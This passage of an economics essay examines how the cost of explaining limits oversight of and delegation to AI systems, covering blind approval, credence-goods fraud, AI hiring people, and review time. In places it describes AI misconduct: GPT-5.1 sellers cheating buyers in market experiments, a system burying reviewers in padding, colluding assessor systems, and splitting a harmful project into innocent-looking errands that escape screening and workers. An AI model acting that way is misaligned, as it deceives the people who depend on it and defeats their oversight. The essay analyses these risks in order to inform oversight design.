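With cubic costs, each side spends a third of what it expects to gain. The client spends about $53 on effort for an expected benefit of $160, which leaves $107. If starting costs the client more than that, perhaps because the client has to learn the notation, the client won't begin, and the expert, expecting this, won't begin either. A small rise in the cost of starting can therefore cut the chance of understanding from 16% to zero. Free explanation also helps here, because it would leave the client with $298, enough to cover a much higher starting cost.

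So far, the client has had to decide how hard to study before finding out how good the explanation is. A client who can judge the quality first will give more attention to a clearer explanation, so the expert has a reason to write more clearly. In the example, this raises the chance of understanding from 16% to 24%.

Early success also makes later success more likely. When the client doesn't know how motivated the expert is, understanding the first part of an explanation is a sign that the expert is trying. Both sides then work harder on the next part. An early failure can end the conversation, even if the client would have understood a later part.

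Most people use AI systems through back-and-forth conversation, which Dewatripont and Tirole leave to future research. They expect questions to help the expert adapt to the listener. But both sides might try less hard at first, knowing they had a second chance.

### Approving a plan and carrying it out

Dewatripont and Tirole distinguish between supervisory and executive uses of an explanation. A journal editor's use of a proof is supervisory, because the editor reads it only to decide whether to publish it. A mathematician who wants to extend the theorem makes executive use of the proof, because they can't extend it without understanding how the proof works.

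People make supervisory use of an AI system's explanations when they oversee it by approving its plans, and executive use when they receive a task from it or have to build what it designed. The paper is about firms, politics and academic life, so applying it to AI is an inference. But it covers both uses with one set of equations, which makes it the closest formal link between oversight and delegation.

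The two uses lead to the same efforts as long as the client leans against the proposal, but to different efforts once the client leans in favour. A client who only has to approve will then do so even without understanding any of it. If the expert doesn't know whether the proposal suits the client, explaining can only turn a certain yes into a possible no, so the expert stops explaining and the client stops listening.

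The table applies the invented figures to clients with different levels of confidence in the proposal.

| Client's confidence that the proposal is good | Only approves: chance of understanding | Only approves: average gain | Must understand: chance of understanding | Must understand: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | $55 | 10% | $55 |
| 49% | 15% | $100 | 15% | $100 |
| 51% | 0% | $40 | 17% | $113 |
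| 60% | 0% | $400 | 23% | $184 |

When confidence rises from 49% to 51%, the approving client's gain falls from $100 to $40, while the expert's rises from $100 to $2,000. Dewatripont and Tirole prove more generally that a client who only approves can lose when the two sides' interests match more closely, though a client who must understand always gains.

With enough trust, a client gains on average by approving proposals blindly. At 60% confidence, the approving client makes $400 on average, but adopts a bad proposal four times in ten. A supervisor who has more to lose from a bad proposal than to gain from a good one should require more confidence. Blind approval produces an average gain when confidence exceeds the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. If a bad grid plan would do 99 times as much harm as a good one would do good, the threshold is 99%. A system with a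 good enough record could still pass it, and the engineers would then have no reason to read its explanations.

If developers train an AI system on whether people approve of its answers, it could end up with an incentive to explain only as much as approval requires, similar to the incentive a commission gives a salesperson.

### Keeping the explanation going

A client can sometimes prevent this breakdown by treating a missing or baffling explanation as a bad sign. This works when the expert knows whether the proposal is good for the client, because an expert with a good proposal then has to explain it to get it approved. With the figures above, the client does better by insisting on an explanation until its confidence in the proposal reaches about 57%. Above that, approving without an explanation gives the client a better result on average, so a rule requiring explanations would have to bind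 the client too.

An organisation can also change how much its reviewers have at stake. Dewatripont and Tirole cite psychology experiments in which people thought harder about a message if they expected to explain it to someone else later, and less hard if they shared responsibility for judging it. Suppose four reviewers share a decision and each feels only a quarter of the stake. B then falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and each reviewer's chance of understanding falls from 16% to 4%. If the expert deals with them separately, the chance that at least one understands is about 15%, slightly below the 16% for one reviewer who feels fully responsible.

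More material doesn't necessarily help a reviewer. Managers sometimes bury a board of directors in minor information to keep it from finding the sensitive issues quickly, and patent attorneys cite large numbers of loosely related patents for the same reason. This works because some matters need long documents, so a long one doesn't prove bad intent. Handing over very little would look more suspicious. The tactic takes a patent attorney some effort, but an AI system can add a hundred pages with almost no effort.

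### When cues replace reasons

A busy client may look for cues about the expert instead of studying the proposal. For an AI system, these might be test results or a record of past work. Dewatripont and Tirole show that the effect of a cue depends on how favourable it is. In the example, a cue that lowers the client's confidence from 49% to 40% reduces the chance of understanding from 15% to 10%, because the proposal seems less worth studying. A cue that raises confidence from 40% to 49% has the opposite effect. If the client only has to approve, a cue that raises confidence above 50% ends the explanation.

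A moderately good reputation therefore encourages people to study what an expert offers, while an excellent one lets them accept it without studying it. A supervisor can safely skip this study only if the expert's record covers the kind of failure the supervisor is worried about.

Cues can also be hard to read. An anthropologist can quickly judge another anthropologist's list of publications, but an economist would first have to find out which journals matter. A manager who wants to choose an AI system by its test scores would likewise have to find out what the tests measure.

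### Services whose quality buyers cannot judge

Markets for expert services show what can happen when clients don't understand what they are buying. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a buyer who has either a small problem or a big one, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment fixes only the small problem, while an expensive one fixes either. Economists call such services credence goods because the buyer often has to take their quality on trust, even after the purchase.

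A dishonest seller can undertreat, by providing the cheap treatment when the buyer needs the expensive one; overtreat, for example by replacing an engine that only needed oil; or overcharge, by doing the cheap job and billing for the expensive one. Only undertreatment leaves the buyer with a car that doesn't run. A mechanic who overtreats everyone will still have many satisfied customers, so a good record is weak evidence of honesty in this kind of service.

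*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews field experiments on how often sellers take advantage of customers. In Switzerland, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. In Austria, computer repair shops charged about €70 on average for a repair, and over 80% more when the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay.

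How much a buyer seems to know affects how the seller treats them. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, sent undercover passengers on 348 taxi rides in Athens. Some behaved like locals, while others told the driver they didn't know the city. Drivers took the newcomers on detours about twice as long as those who seemed local. When passengers spoke English instead of Greek, and so also seemed unfamiliar with the fare system, the share of rides with false charges rose from 6% to 22%.

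Knowing a little can also hurt the client. In a German experiment with computer repairs, customers who suggested the correct diagnosis paid about the same as those who suggested nothing, but those who suggested a wrong one paid twice as much. A customer who brings a wrong guess from a chatbot takes the same risk.

### Doctors as patients

Patients who are doctors hardly need their treatment explained to them. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) compared doctors' first births in California with those of other mothers from educated families. Most hospitals and obstetricians there earn more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth. In those hospitals, about 29% of the other mothers had a caesarean, and the rate for doctors was 2.1 percentage points lower after adjusting for age, health risks and other differences.

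The whole gap came from operations that obstetricians decided on after labour had begun. The guidelines for that decision are often vague, and a woman in labour has little time to learn the medicine or find another obstetrician. Patients who are doctors have already spent years learning the medicine that other patients would need to understand.

Some hospitals belong to a health insurer, which saves money when mothers have fewer caesareans. At these hospitals, the caesarean rate for mothers who weren't doctors was almost five percentage points lower than elsewhere, while the rate for mothers who were doctors was about the same. Money seems to have influenced how obstetricians treated patients only when the patients couldn't judge the advice.

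Doctors who give birth may differ from other mothers in ways the data don't capture, and obstetricians may take more care with colleagues. Johnson and Rehavi tested the second possibility with records from Texas, which include the doctors' specialties. Mothers whose specialty was relevant to childbirth or surgery had a caesarean rate about four points lower than other educated mothers. For doctors in other fields, who were also colleagues, the gap was only about one point. This suggests that knowledge is the main reason for the lower rate.

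Doctors who gave birth in the hospitals where caesareans paid more also had fewer infections and serious tears, so they don't seem to have avoided surgery by taking greater risks. Changing the incentives was a cruder remedy, because other mothers in the insurer's hospitals had fewer operations but serious tears and heavy bleeding were more common among them.

Johnson and Rehavi's explanation holds even if only some patients are experts. In their model, an obstetrician who gives self-serving advice risks annoying a patient who sees through it. In the simplest version, the distortion in the advice is proportional to (1 − q)/2q, where q is the chance that the patient can judge the advice. Raising q from 10% to 50% reduces the distortion to a ninth.

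For AI systems, this suggests that supervisors might get much of the benefit of understanding every proposal by closely studying a random sample. Sampling would work as a deterrent only if some human experts could follow the sampled proposals and the system responded to the risk of exposure as an obstetrician does.

### Which remedies carry over to AI experts

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the right prices can remove sellers' reason to cheat. For example, a cheap treatment might cost the seller $2 and an expensive one $6. If the law makes sellers liable for fixing the problem, they can't undertreat. Competing sellers then charge one price for everything, which leaves them no reason to lie about the diagnosis. If buyers can instead verify which treatment they received, sellers can't charge for one they didn't provide. They can then win customers with prices such as $3 and $7, which earn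 them $1 on either treatment and so give them no reason to recommend the wrong one.

The theory predicts the effects of liability better than those of verification. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, describes a large laboratory experiment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that liability made markets in that experiment much more efficient, while verification made little difference.

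Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran similar markets with the language model GPT-5.1 as both sellers and buyers. When each market lasted one round, trade mostly collapsed unless sellers were liable or had instructions to care about everyone's total gain. Over 16 rounds, low prices attracted most buyers, but sellers without such instructions kept cheating. Buyers responded to how low the prices were, but not to what the difference between prices revealed about the seller's incentives. Verification did no better than having no rules, and letting sellers build a reputation had small and inconsistent effects.

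Liability therefore looks like the most promising remedy to carry over, but it worked perfectly in these experiments because the rules forced sellers to solve the problem. In practice, someone has to prove that the expert was at fault. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a repaired car may later break down for an unrelated reason and a patient may get worse after good treatment. A power grid designed for 2035 would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A court would also need a person or company to hold responsible, since an AI system has no money of its own to lose.

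Another remedy is to separate diagnosis from treatment, as when doctors prescribe drugs but pharmacists sell them. An adviser who earns nothing from the treatment has less reason to recommend too much of it. In a laboratory experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, separation reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%, and the overall gain was not statistically significant.

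Separating diagnosis from repair is also wasteful when diagnosis is most of the work. A mechanic who has opened a gearbox to find the fault can usually fix it with little extra effort. This objection is weaker for AI, because a second system can often read the same files in minutes. A company could have one system assess its grid and another design the changes. But the arrangement fails if the two systems collude against the client, and it helps little if they tend to miss the same problems.

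Second opinions discourage a seller from exaggerating, because the buyer may go elsewhere. But in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, some buyers then pay for two diagnoses, which limits the benefit. AI systems can make the extra diagnosis almost free. Most of the burden then falls on the client, who has to spend time working out which answer to believe when the two conflict. Debate between AI systems is an organised form of second opinion, meant to make such disagreements easier to judge.

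AI also offers a remedy that human experts can't, which is to write down what the expert is trying to achieve. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), human sellers could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. Many told it to put the total gain ahead of their own profit. When buyers could see the objective, these sellers won business from the selfish ones, and the markets did better than those with only human sellers. When buyers couldn't see it, the advantage disappeared.

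A published objective is a cue that takes little effort to read. The buyers in the experiment could rely on it because it was the instruction the model had actually received. A company that buys advice from an AI system would also need evidence that the system follows its instructions, including when the company can't judge the advice.

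## When instructing people costs more than trading with them gains

In most of the examples so far, people bought work or advice from an AI system. When a system hires people instead, explaining the job also takes the system's time, which may be worth far more than the job.

People who doubt that advanced AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace agrees, but disputes the usual explanation that ants have nothing to offer. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, or carry glue into cracks. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and Grace guesses that $5 worth might tempt them away from foraging. By a similarly rough estimate, a colony can carry about 70 grams a day, enough to clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an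 hour.

Nobody can hire ants because nobody can tell them what to do or what they would get for it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. AI systems and people can already talk to each other, so Grace concludes that the main barrier to trade with ants won't apply to trade between AI systems and people.

Grace thinks a few shared concepts would be enough for useful trade, even if people could never grasp most of an AI system's ideas. For example, if people could tell ants only that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

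This shows that trade is possible, but not that it is worthwhile. Suppose the cafeteria would otherwise pay a person $35 for an hour's sweeping, so the ants save it $30. If a manager earning the same hourly wage had to explain the job again every day, the ants would cost more than the person once the explanation took more than about 51 minutes.

Grace also concedes that people will probably become less useful to AI systems than ants could be to people. Ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything people do. Even then, Grace thinks people might keep some niche uses for a while.

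### Being worse at everything

Comparative advantage explains why a party that is worse at everything can still be worth trading with. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) gives the example of two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
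| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania, but its lead is bigger in buns. It makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, which saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

The example leaves out the work of arranging the swap. If that work took Freedonia more than an hour, it would do better to make everything itself, unless Sylvania offered more hot dogs for the same buns.

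The economics writer Noah Smith has used comparative advantage to argue that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything, because a shortage of something such as chips would limit the number of AI systems and keep them busy with more valuable work. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that an AI system will often finish a job in less time than a client would need to explain it to a person. The client would also have to find that person and agree on a price. People might do worse work with the same materials, and jobs might change too quickly for them to keep up.

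A reader of that reply defended Smith, arguing that if AI systems could be curing diseases or developing fusion power, their time would be so expensive that clients would put up with the extra trouble of hiring people.

This defence works best when a person instructs the worker. If the AI system has to do it, the high value of its time is a reason to hire someone but also makes instructing them expensive.

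### A ten-dollar job

Suppose a minute of a machine's time is worth $1 in other work. The machine could do a job in ten minutes or hire a person to do it for $6. Finding, instructing and checking the person would take the machine three minutes. Hiring the person therefore saves $10 and costs $9, a gain of $1.

If the machine becomes ten times as productive at everything, the job would take it only one minute, but that minute is worth $10, so it still saves $10 by hiring someone. Whether it should hire someone depends on how much of its time the explanation, which used to take three minutes, now takes.

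| Dollars per job | Original machine | Ten times as productive, dealing with the person takes 3 minutes | Ten times as productive, dealing with the person takes 0.3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time saved | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Person's pay | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Machine time spent on the person | −3 | −30 | −3 |
| **Gain from trade** | **1** | **−26** | **1** |

Trade ends if dealing with the person still takes three minutes of the machine's time, even if the person worked for free. If the machine instead gives instructions ten times as fast and does other work while it waits for replies, trade continues as before.

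There are also cases in between. Let f be the part of the three minutes that the machine cannot shorten or use for anything else, and let g be the number of times more productive it becomes. The rest of the three minutes still costs 3 − f dollars, while the fixed part now costs g × f dollars. The gain is therefore 10 − 6 − (3 − f) − gf, or

**gain = 1 − (g − 1) × f**

When the machine is ten times as productive, trade continues only if the fixed wait is shorter than about seven seconds. At a hundred times, the limit is about 0.6 seconds. If productivity keeps rising, any fixed wait will eventually end this trade. The argument therefore depends on what the machine must wait for.

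Computing power is probably a small part of the cost of explaining things to people. A language model does no computing while it waits for a reply, so its chips can serve other users. The computing a conversation takes depends mainly on how many words the two sides exchange, so a slow reader requires little more than a fast one.

Other things are harder to use during a wait. A crane may stand idle while its crew reads the instructions, or a whole project may stall until someone reports what is in a basement. A delay that holds up work worth $10 a minute costs as much as if the AI system itself were waiting.

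The machine might also have more to explain. In Truong and colleagues' model, an expert who learns ten times as much while the common ground stays the same needs ten times as many attempts to find a shared concept. A machine that made those attempts ten times as fast would still need three minutes, which would now cost $30. A simple offer such as Grace's plate of honey avoids this problem because it takes the same time to explain however much the speaker knows.

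The example also assumes that the machine improves equally at everything. Suppose it became ten times better at its other work but no better at this job, perhaps because the job involves climbing a pylon. Doing the job would then take the machine ten minutes worth $10 each. It would gain $64 by hiring the person, even if dealing with them took the full three minutes. Uneven progress can therefore make people more valuable to a machine while the unevenness lasts.

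Mistakes reduce the gain from trade. If the person fails one time in ten and the machine then has to do the job itself, the expected cost is $1, which eliminates the original gain.

### A partner that needs less explaining

Even a profitable trade ends if the buyer can get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky argues that comparative advantage rests on the assumption that both parties will continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of feeding them.

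Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sunlight. An AI system that wanted all the Sun's energy would give up less than a billionth of it by leaving Earth its share. If the system didn't care about people, it would have no reason to leave them that light unless they could use it to produce more of what the system wanted than the system could itself.

Much of this argument is about power, which is separate from explanation cost. Force is also a poor way to obtain most services. As Grace points out, attacking an ant colony yields dirt and some crumbs, but it doesn't get a pipe cleaned.

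But a replacement worker does provide the service, and a system that builds its own workers can make them easy to instruct. It could load everything a robot needs to know directly into the robot's memory.

Suppose a robot did the ten-dollar job for $4, including instructions, while a person cost $9 ($6 in pay and $3 in machine time). If the robot cost $50,000 to develop, the $5 saved on each job would cover that cost after 10,000 jobs. People would tend to lose common jobs first, because the savings on a rare job might never cover the cost of developing a special robot. A general-purpose robot would weaken this protection, since its owner could spread the development cost over many kinds of work.

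Once the robot existed, the person would have to accept less than $1 to compete with it, because the machine would still spend $3 on dealing with them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or keeps pay above a given level. It also names work that customers may prefer people to do, such as entertainment, professional sport and companionship. But that demand comes from other people, so it doesn't show that an AI system would need human workers for its own purposes.

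Dogs are a difficult case for Grace's argument. People communicate with dogs well enough to have them herd sheep or guard a house, yet people mostly breed and own them instead of bargaining with them. Communication makes trade possible, but the stronger party may still prefer another arrangement.

### What a replaceable worker earns

In the ten-dollar job, a person could earn at most $7. The machine spends another $3 on dealing with them, so at any higher price it would do the work itself. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives a similar limit for a whole economy, assuming that computers can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit.

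Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and accessory work, which doesn't. Energy production and logistics are possible bottlenecks, while crafts and fine dining may be accessory.

In the model, the number of workers is fixed while computing power grows, so any bottleneck that depended on people alone would hold everything else back. Computers therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might seem to imply that people would take over some of it. People can still do some bottleneck work alongside computers, or do accessory work that isn't worth the computing power.

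In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output becomes

**output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)**

A is the value of what one unit of computing power produces. Each worker earns A multiplied by the computing power needed to replace them. If A were $2 and replacing an hour of someone's work took 50 units, that person would earn $100 an hour.

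In the long run, that wage stops growing even though the economy doesn't. Suppose replacing the entire workforce would take 100 million units of computing power. Workers would receive 10% of all income if the economy had 900 million units, and 0.1% if it had 99.9 billion. People who do the accessory work that computers don't do earn less than the cost of replacing them, because plenty of workers are already available for it.

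Restrepo's equations add human work directly to what computers produce, as if nobody had to specify, explain or check it. Including the computing power needed for this, which goes beyond the paper, would lower the limit on wages. If instructing and checking a worker took 15 units of computing power for each hour of work, the employer would save only 35 of the 50 units and would pay at most $70. If it took more than 50 units, the employer would do better to use computers even if the person worked for free.

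These results describe where such an economy ends up, but not how long it would take to get there. Until computers can do every kind of work, some people will be worth much more to an AI system than the computing power their work saves, because no amount of computing power could replace them.

### Software that hires people

The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, agents can search for workers by skill or location and message them directly, or post a task with a budget and invite applications. The site suggests tasks such as collecting parcels, checking something in person, signing documents and running errands. Workers send proof, such as photographs, and the site's policy is to pay them only once the agent is fully satisfied.

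According to heise online, people rather than AI agents write some of the requests, and some are nonsense, probably meant to feed the excitement about AI agents.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through connections meant for software and the other 204 through the ordinary website. These counts don't show how many tasks came from AI systems acting on their own, because a person can use a software connection and a program can operate a website.

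Some posts looked automatic, with new tasks appearing in bursts and several accounts using the same template. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, posted small parts of larger jobs. Another asked for an urgent delivery. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was behind either account.

Finding willing workers was easy. The tasks had attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per task, and the median pay on offer was $25 per worker. But the site listed only 37 tasks as completed, and for 35 of those it listed no hired worker. One researcher applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, did it and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Software can therefore give people instructions with little effort, but the site offers little evidence that either side gained much in its first weeks.

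### Errands and work that needs context

Most of the suggested tasks on RentAHuman need very little explanation. To deliver a parcel, a courier needs an address and a deadline, and can prove the delivery with a photograph. One post can also instruct many people. Some social media tasks on the site called for 500 workers to do the same thing, so spending $3 of machine time on the instructions would cost less than a cent per worker.

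Simple work need not be physical, since almost 92% of the tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar collected were open to people working remotely. As AI systems improve, they may be able to do more of this remote work themselves, which would leave people with errands that require being in a particular place.

Other work depends on far more shared context. Suppose an AI system asked someone to negotiate with a farmer over the route of a new power line. The negotiator would need to know which routes were acceptable, how much the company could pay and what it had promised the neighbours. A photograph of the signed agreement would show that the farmer had signed, but not that the terms were good. A construction crew faces a similar problem if it has to understand an unfamiliar design before building it.

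Sometimes the worker already has the context. A local engineer can say which access roads flood in spring without hearing the rest of the system's plan. The conversation must be much longer if the system doesn't know what to ask, or if the engineer has to understand the plan to see which facts matter.

Workers can also build up context over time. Suppose an initial briefing for the ten-dollar job used $60 of machine time and reduced the cost of dealing with the person from $3 to $1 per job. The briefing would pay for itself after 30 jobs. This favours long-term employment over one-off tasks, unless the work changes so quickly that the briefing goes out of date.

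A system can also keep explanations short by leaving out the purpose of the work, which makes misuse harder for workers to notice. On RentAHuman, workers see a task's description but not its purpose. They also couldn't reliably tell who was hiring them, because the site labelled the poster as human on all 99 tasks that came through software connections.

Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on the 303 tasks. The rules flagged 52 as possible abuse, such as creating fraudulent accounts or impersonating someone, and only one was a false alarm. Such screening takes almost no human time, but it can only catch tasks whose descriptions look suspicious. If a system split a harmful project into errands that each looked innocent, both the rules and the workers would probably miss it.

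## The human time needed to specify and review delegated work

An AI system that hires a person gains only if the person's work saves more resources than explaining the task uses. The same is true when a person hands a task to an AI system, where the resource used is mostly the person's own time.

Suppose a task would take someone H hours alone. To delegate it, they spend s hours writing the task specification and r hours reviewing the result, which is usable with probability w. If it isn't usable, they do the whole task themselves. Delegation then takes s + r + (1 − w)H hours on average, which is less than H when

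**s + r < wH**

If a four-hour task takes one hour to specify and review, delegating it saves time as long as the result is usable more than 25% of the time. If specifying and reviewing take three and a half hours, the result has to be usable more than 87.5% of the time. A system that succeeds half the time would save an hour on average in the first case and waste an hour and a half in the second.

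The rule doesn't include the machine's speed, because the person can do something else while it works. A machine that becomes ten times faster but no more reliable therefore saves its user no additional time.

The rule assumes that the reviewer always judges the work correctly, that a failed attempt is worthless, and that the person could do the task alone. For work that nobody could do unaided, H is undefined, so the principal has to decide instead whether the work is worth the time needed to specify and review it.

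### What GDPval measured

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by experienced professionals. Experts compared results from AI models with those of a human professional, without being told which was which. For the 220 tasks analysed, professionals estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a result, according to monitoring software.

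One formula for the time that delegation takes is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the machine's working time, only a few minutes, and R is the review time. The formula has no term for the time spent specifying the task.

| Model | Share of results better than the professional's | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with one attempt and a review | Speed-up with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
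| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

With these times, using a model saves time only if more than about 27% of its results are usable (109 divided by 404). GPT-4o's share was well below that, so using it wasted time, and asking it to try again wasted more. GPT-5 produced its results 90 times as fast as a professional, but one attempt with a review saved only about 44 of the 404 minutes, and even that saving would disappear if specifying the task took longer than 44 minutes.

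Newer models succeed more often, but review time limits how much faster they can make the work. Even a model that produced perfect work instantly would make the work only 3.7 times as fast if someone still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result.

The table probably understates how useful GPT-5 was, because it counts a result as usable only if it beat the professional's. Other experts rated only about 29% of a sample of GPT-5's losing results as bad or worse. If the rest were good enough to use, w would be at least 82%, and one attempt with a review would make the work about 2.2 times as fast.

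The 109-minute figure may also overstate the review time for ordinary work. The experts were comparing at least two results and had to read the request and its files first, whereas someone who had set the task would already know them. Patwardhan and colleagues expect reviews to get faster with practice. They also point out that people often review each other's work. A manager who would have checked an employee's report anyway spends little extra time checking a machine's report instead.

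Other omissions make delegation look better than it is. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the formula leaves out the damage such mistakes could do. Careful review can also be inconclusive, since two experts comparing the same results agreed only 71% of the time.

### Putting the request into words

The requests in GDPval are unusually complete. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested versions that averaged 42% of the original length and left out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse with these because it struggled to work out the missing context. People who save time by specifying less may therefore lose it again when the results fail. For a four-hour task, an extra half hour of specifying saves time on average if it raises the chance of a usable result by more than 12.5 percentage points,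 even if the review takes as long as before.

It is hard to know how much detail to include in a request to an AI agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used agents to write software. One explained that if you ask for a route from X to Y with a stop at T, the agent will write a program that does exactly that. The program should also let the user choose how long to stop, but the request didn't mention it. Another developer found it hard to turn scattered ideas into a coherent request in the few seconds people usually spend on one. Others explained too much, such as by telling the agent to use Python when that was already obvious.

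Developers often wrote part of the code themselves to show the agent what they meant. Many also agreed on a plan with the agent before it started, or divided the job into small pieces. A small piece is easier to review and leaves the agent fewer decisions to get wrong, but the developer has to divide the job. Developers who guide the agent in these ways accept a higher s in return for a lower r and a higher w. One developer said it isn't always clear when this guidance takes more effort than the agent saves.

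Instructions save more time relative to the time spent writing them when they apply to many tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and its formatting, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. On a 404-minute task, that increase would save about 20 minutes on average, so three tasks would make up for an hour spent writing such a prompt. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 26.6% of users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents, use shared instructions for complex jobs.

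### Reading what comes back

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that code they hadn't written took longer to review. One spent quite a while trying to change a font size. Another approved every line, because colleagues in meetings would rely on that developer to know how the code worked. In Dewatripont and Tirole's terms, this is executive use, because the developer has to understand the code as well as approve it.

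Corrections add to review time. When an agent fixes one fault, it may also change other parts of the program, so developers felt they had to review everything again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being right, they will review the work twice on average.

With so much to read, the developers took shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan carefully and assumed that the code followed it. Many skimmed the code or the agent's summary of its changes. Many also relied on tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything they wanted. That would move most of the effort from reviewing to specifying, since someone would still have to decide what to test.

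Developers also tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". This shortcut is the most worrying for oversight because it weakens review most when the agent's abilities far exceed the reviewer's.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The break-even rule also favours them, since they reduce r, but it leaves out the harm from errors that a quick review misses. Some developers were much stricter with code for a large existing system than with a prototype.

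Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The developers mostly delegated small tasks, to agents that are now more than a year old. Nobody timed their reviews, so the interviews show what the work consists of but not how long it takes.

Scientists who use AI to write code seem to devise most of their own checks. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) suggests that the tools could supply a small sample dataset with each piece of code. A scientist could then run the code on the sample and see whether the output looked right without reading the code.

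### One helper for many machines

An organisation can save human time by having people deal only with the problems that machines can't solve. The economist Luis Garicano modelled a similar arrangement among people in 2000, in which less knowledgeable workers handle routine problems and pass the hard ones to more knowledgeable colleagues. This arrangement, known as management by exception, saves the experts' time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) quotes Alfred Sloan of General Motors, who wrote in 1924 that routine details "never get up to us".

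Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to Garicano's model. They assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so the helper's hours limit how much a team of people and machines can do. The number of machines that one person can help follows from

**n × c × (1 − F) = 1**

Here n is the number of machines, c is the share of the helper's time that each question takes, and F is the share of problems the machines solve alone. The product of the three terms is the total demand on the helper, who has only one unit of time.

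Suppose each machine takes on one problem a week, the helper works 40 hours, and a question takes two hours, so c is 0.05. If the machines solve 90% of their problems alone, one helper can support 200 of them, because their 20 questions fill the week. If they solve 99% alone, one helper can support 2,000.

But the problems that remain are likely to be the hardest. If each takes ten times as long to explain and resolve, one person can again support only 200 machines. Better machines free up human time only if the number of problems falls faster than the time each one takes rises.

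The model also assumes that workers know when they are stuck. An AI system may instead deliver a wrong answer that looks finished, and nobody will ask the helper about it. To catch such answers, someone has to look at results that the machines consider complete. This changes the condition, in an extension that isn't in the paper, to

**n × [c × (1 − F) + v × F] = 1**

where v is the share of the helper's time spent on each finished result. If the helper glances at each one for 12 minutes (v = 0.005), the number of machines drops from 2,000 to about 183, even with two-hour questions and 99% of problems solved. Most of the week now goes on results that needed no help. A machine that reliably recognises its own failures could therefore save more human time than one that fails slightly less often.

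### Who earns more

In this model, AI's effect on wages depends on what the AI system knows and whether it can work by itself. If it can, and it knows about as much as the people who used to do routine work, it takes over some of that work and pushes people towards solving harder problems. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can direct many cheap machines, while the least knowledgeable lose because they face new competition and the best experts now spend their time helping machines.

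If the AI system instead knows as much as the experts, some experts move back into routine work. The least knowledgeable people gain in this case because they can get cheap advice from the AI system. The most knowledgeable people still gain.

An AI system that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, since it answers their questions without competing for their jobs. But the economy produces less than if the system could also do the work. A rule that requires a person to carry out every task would therefore reduce both inequality and output.

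In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs study what happens when AI is better than people at some parts of a problem and worse at others. The outcome depends on whether people and machines can combine partial solutions or can only share whole ones.

An AI system might be excellent at electrical calculations but know little about the ground under a planned power line. If a local engineer knows the ground, that knowledge is valuable. As the system learns more about the ground, the engineer has less to add and earns less, so wages are highest while AI is strong in some areas and weak in others.

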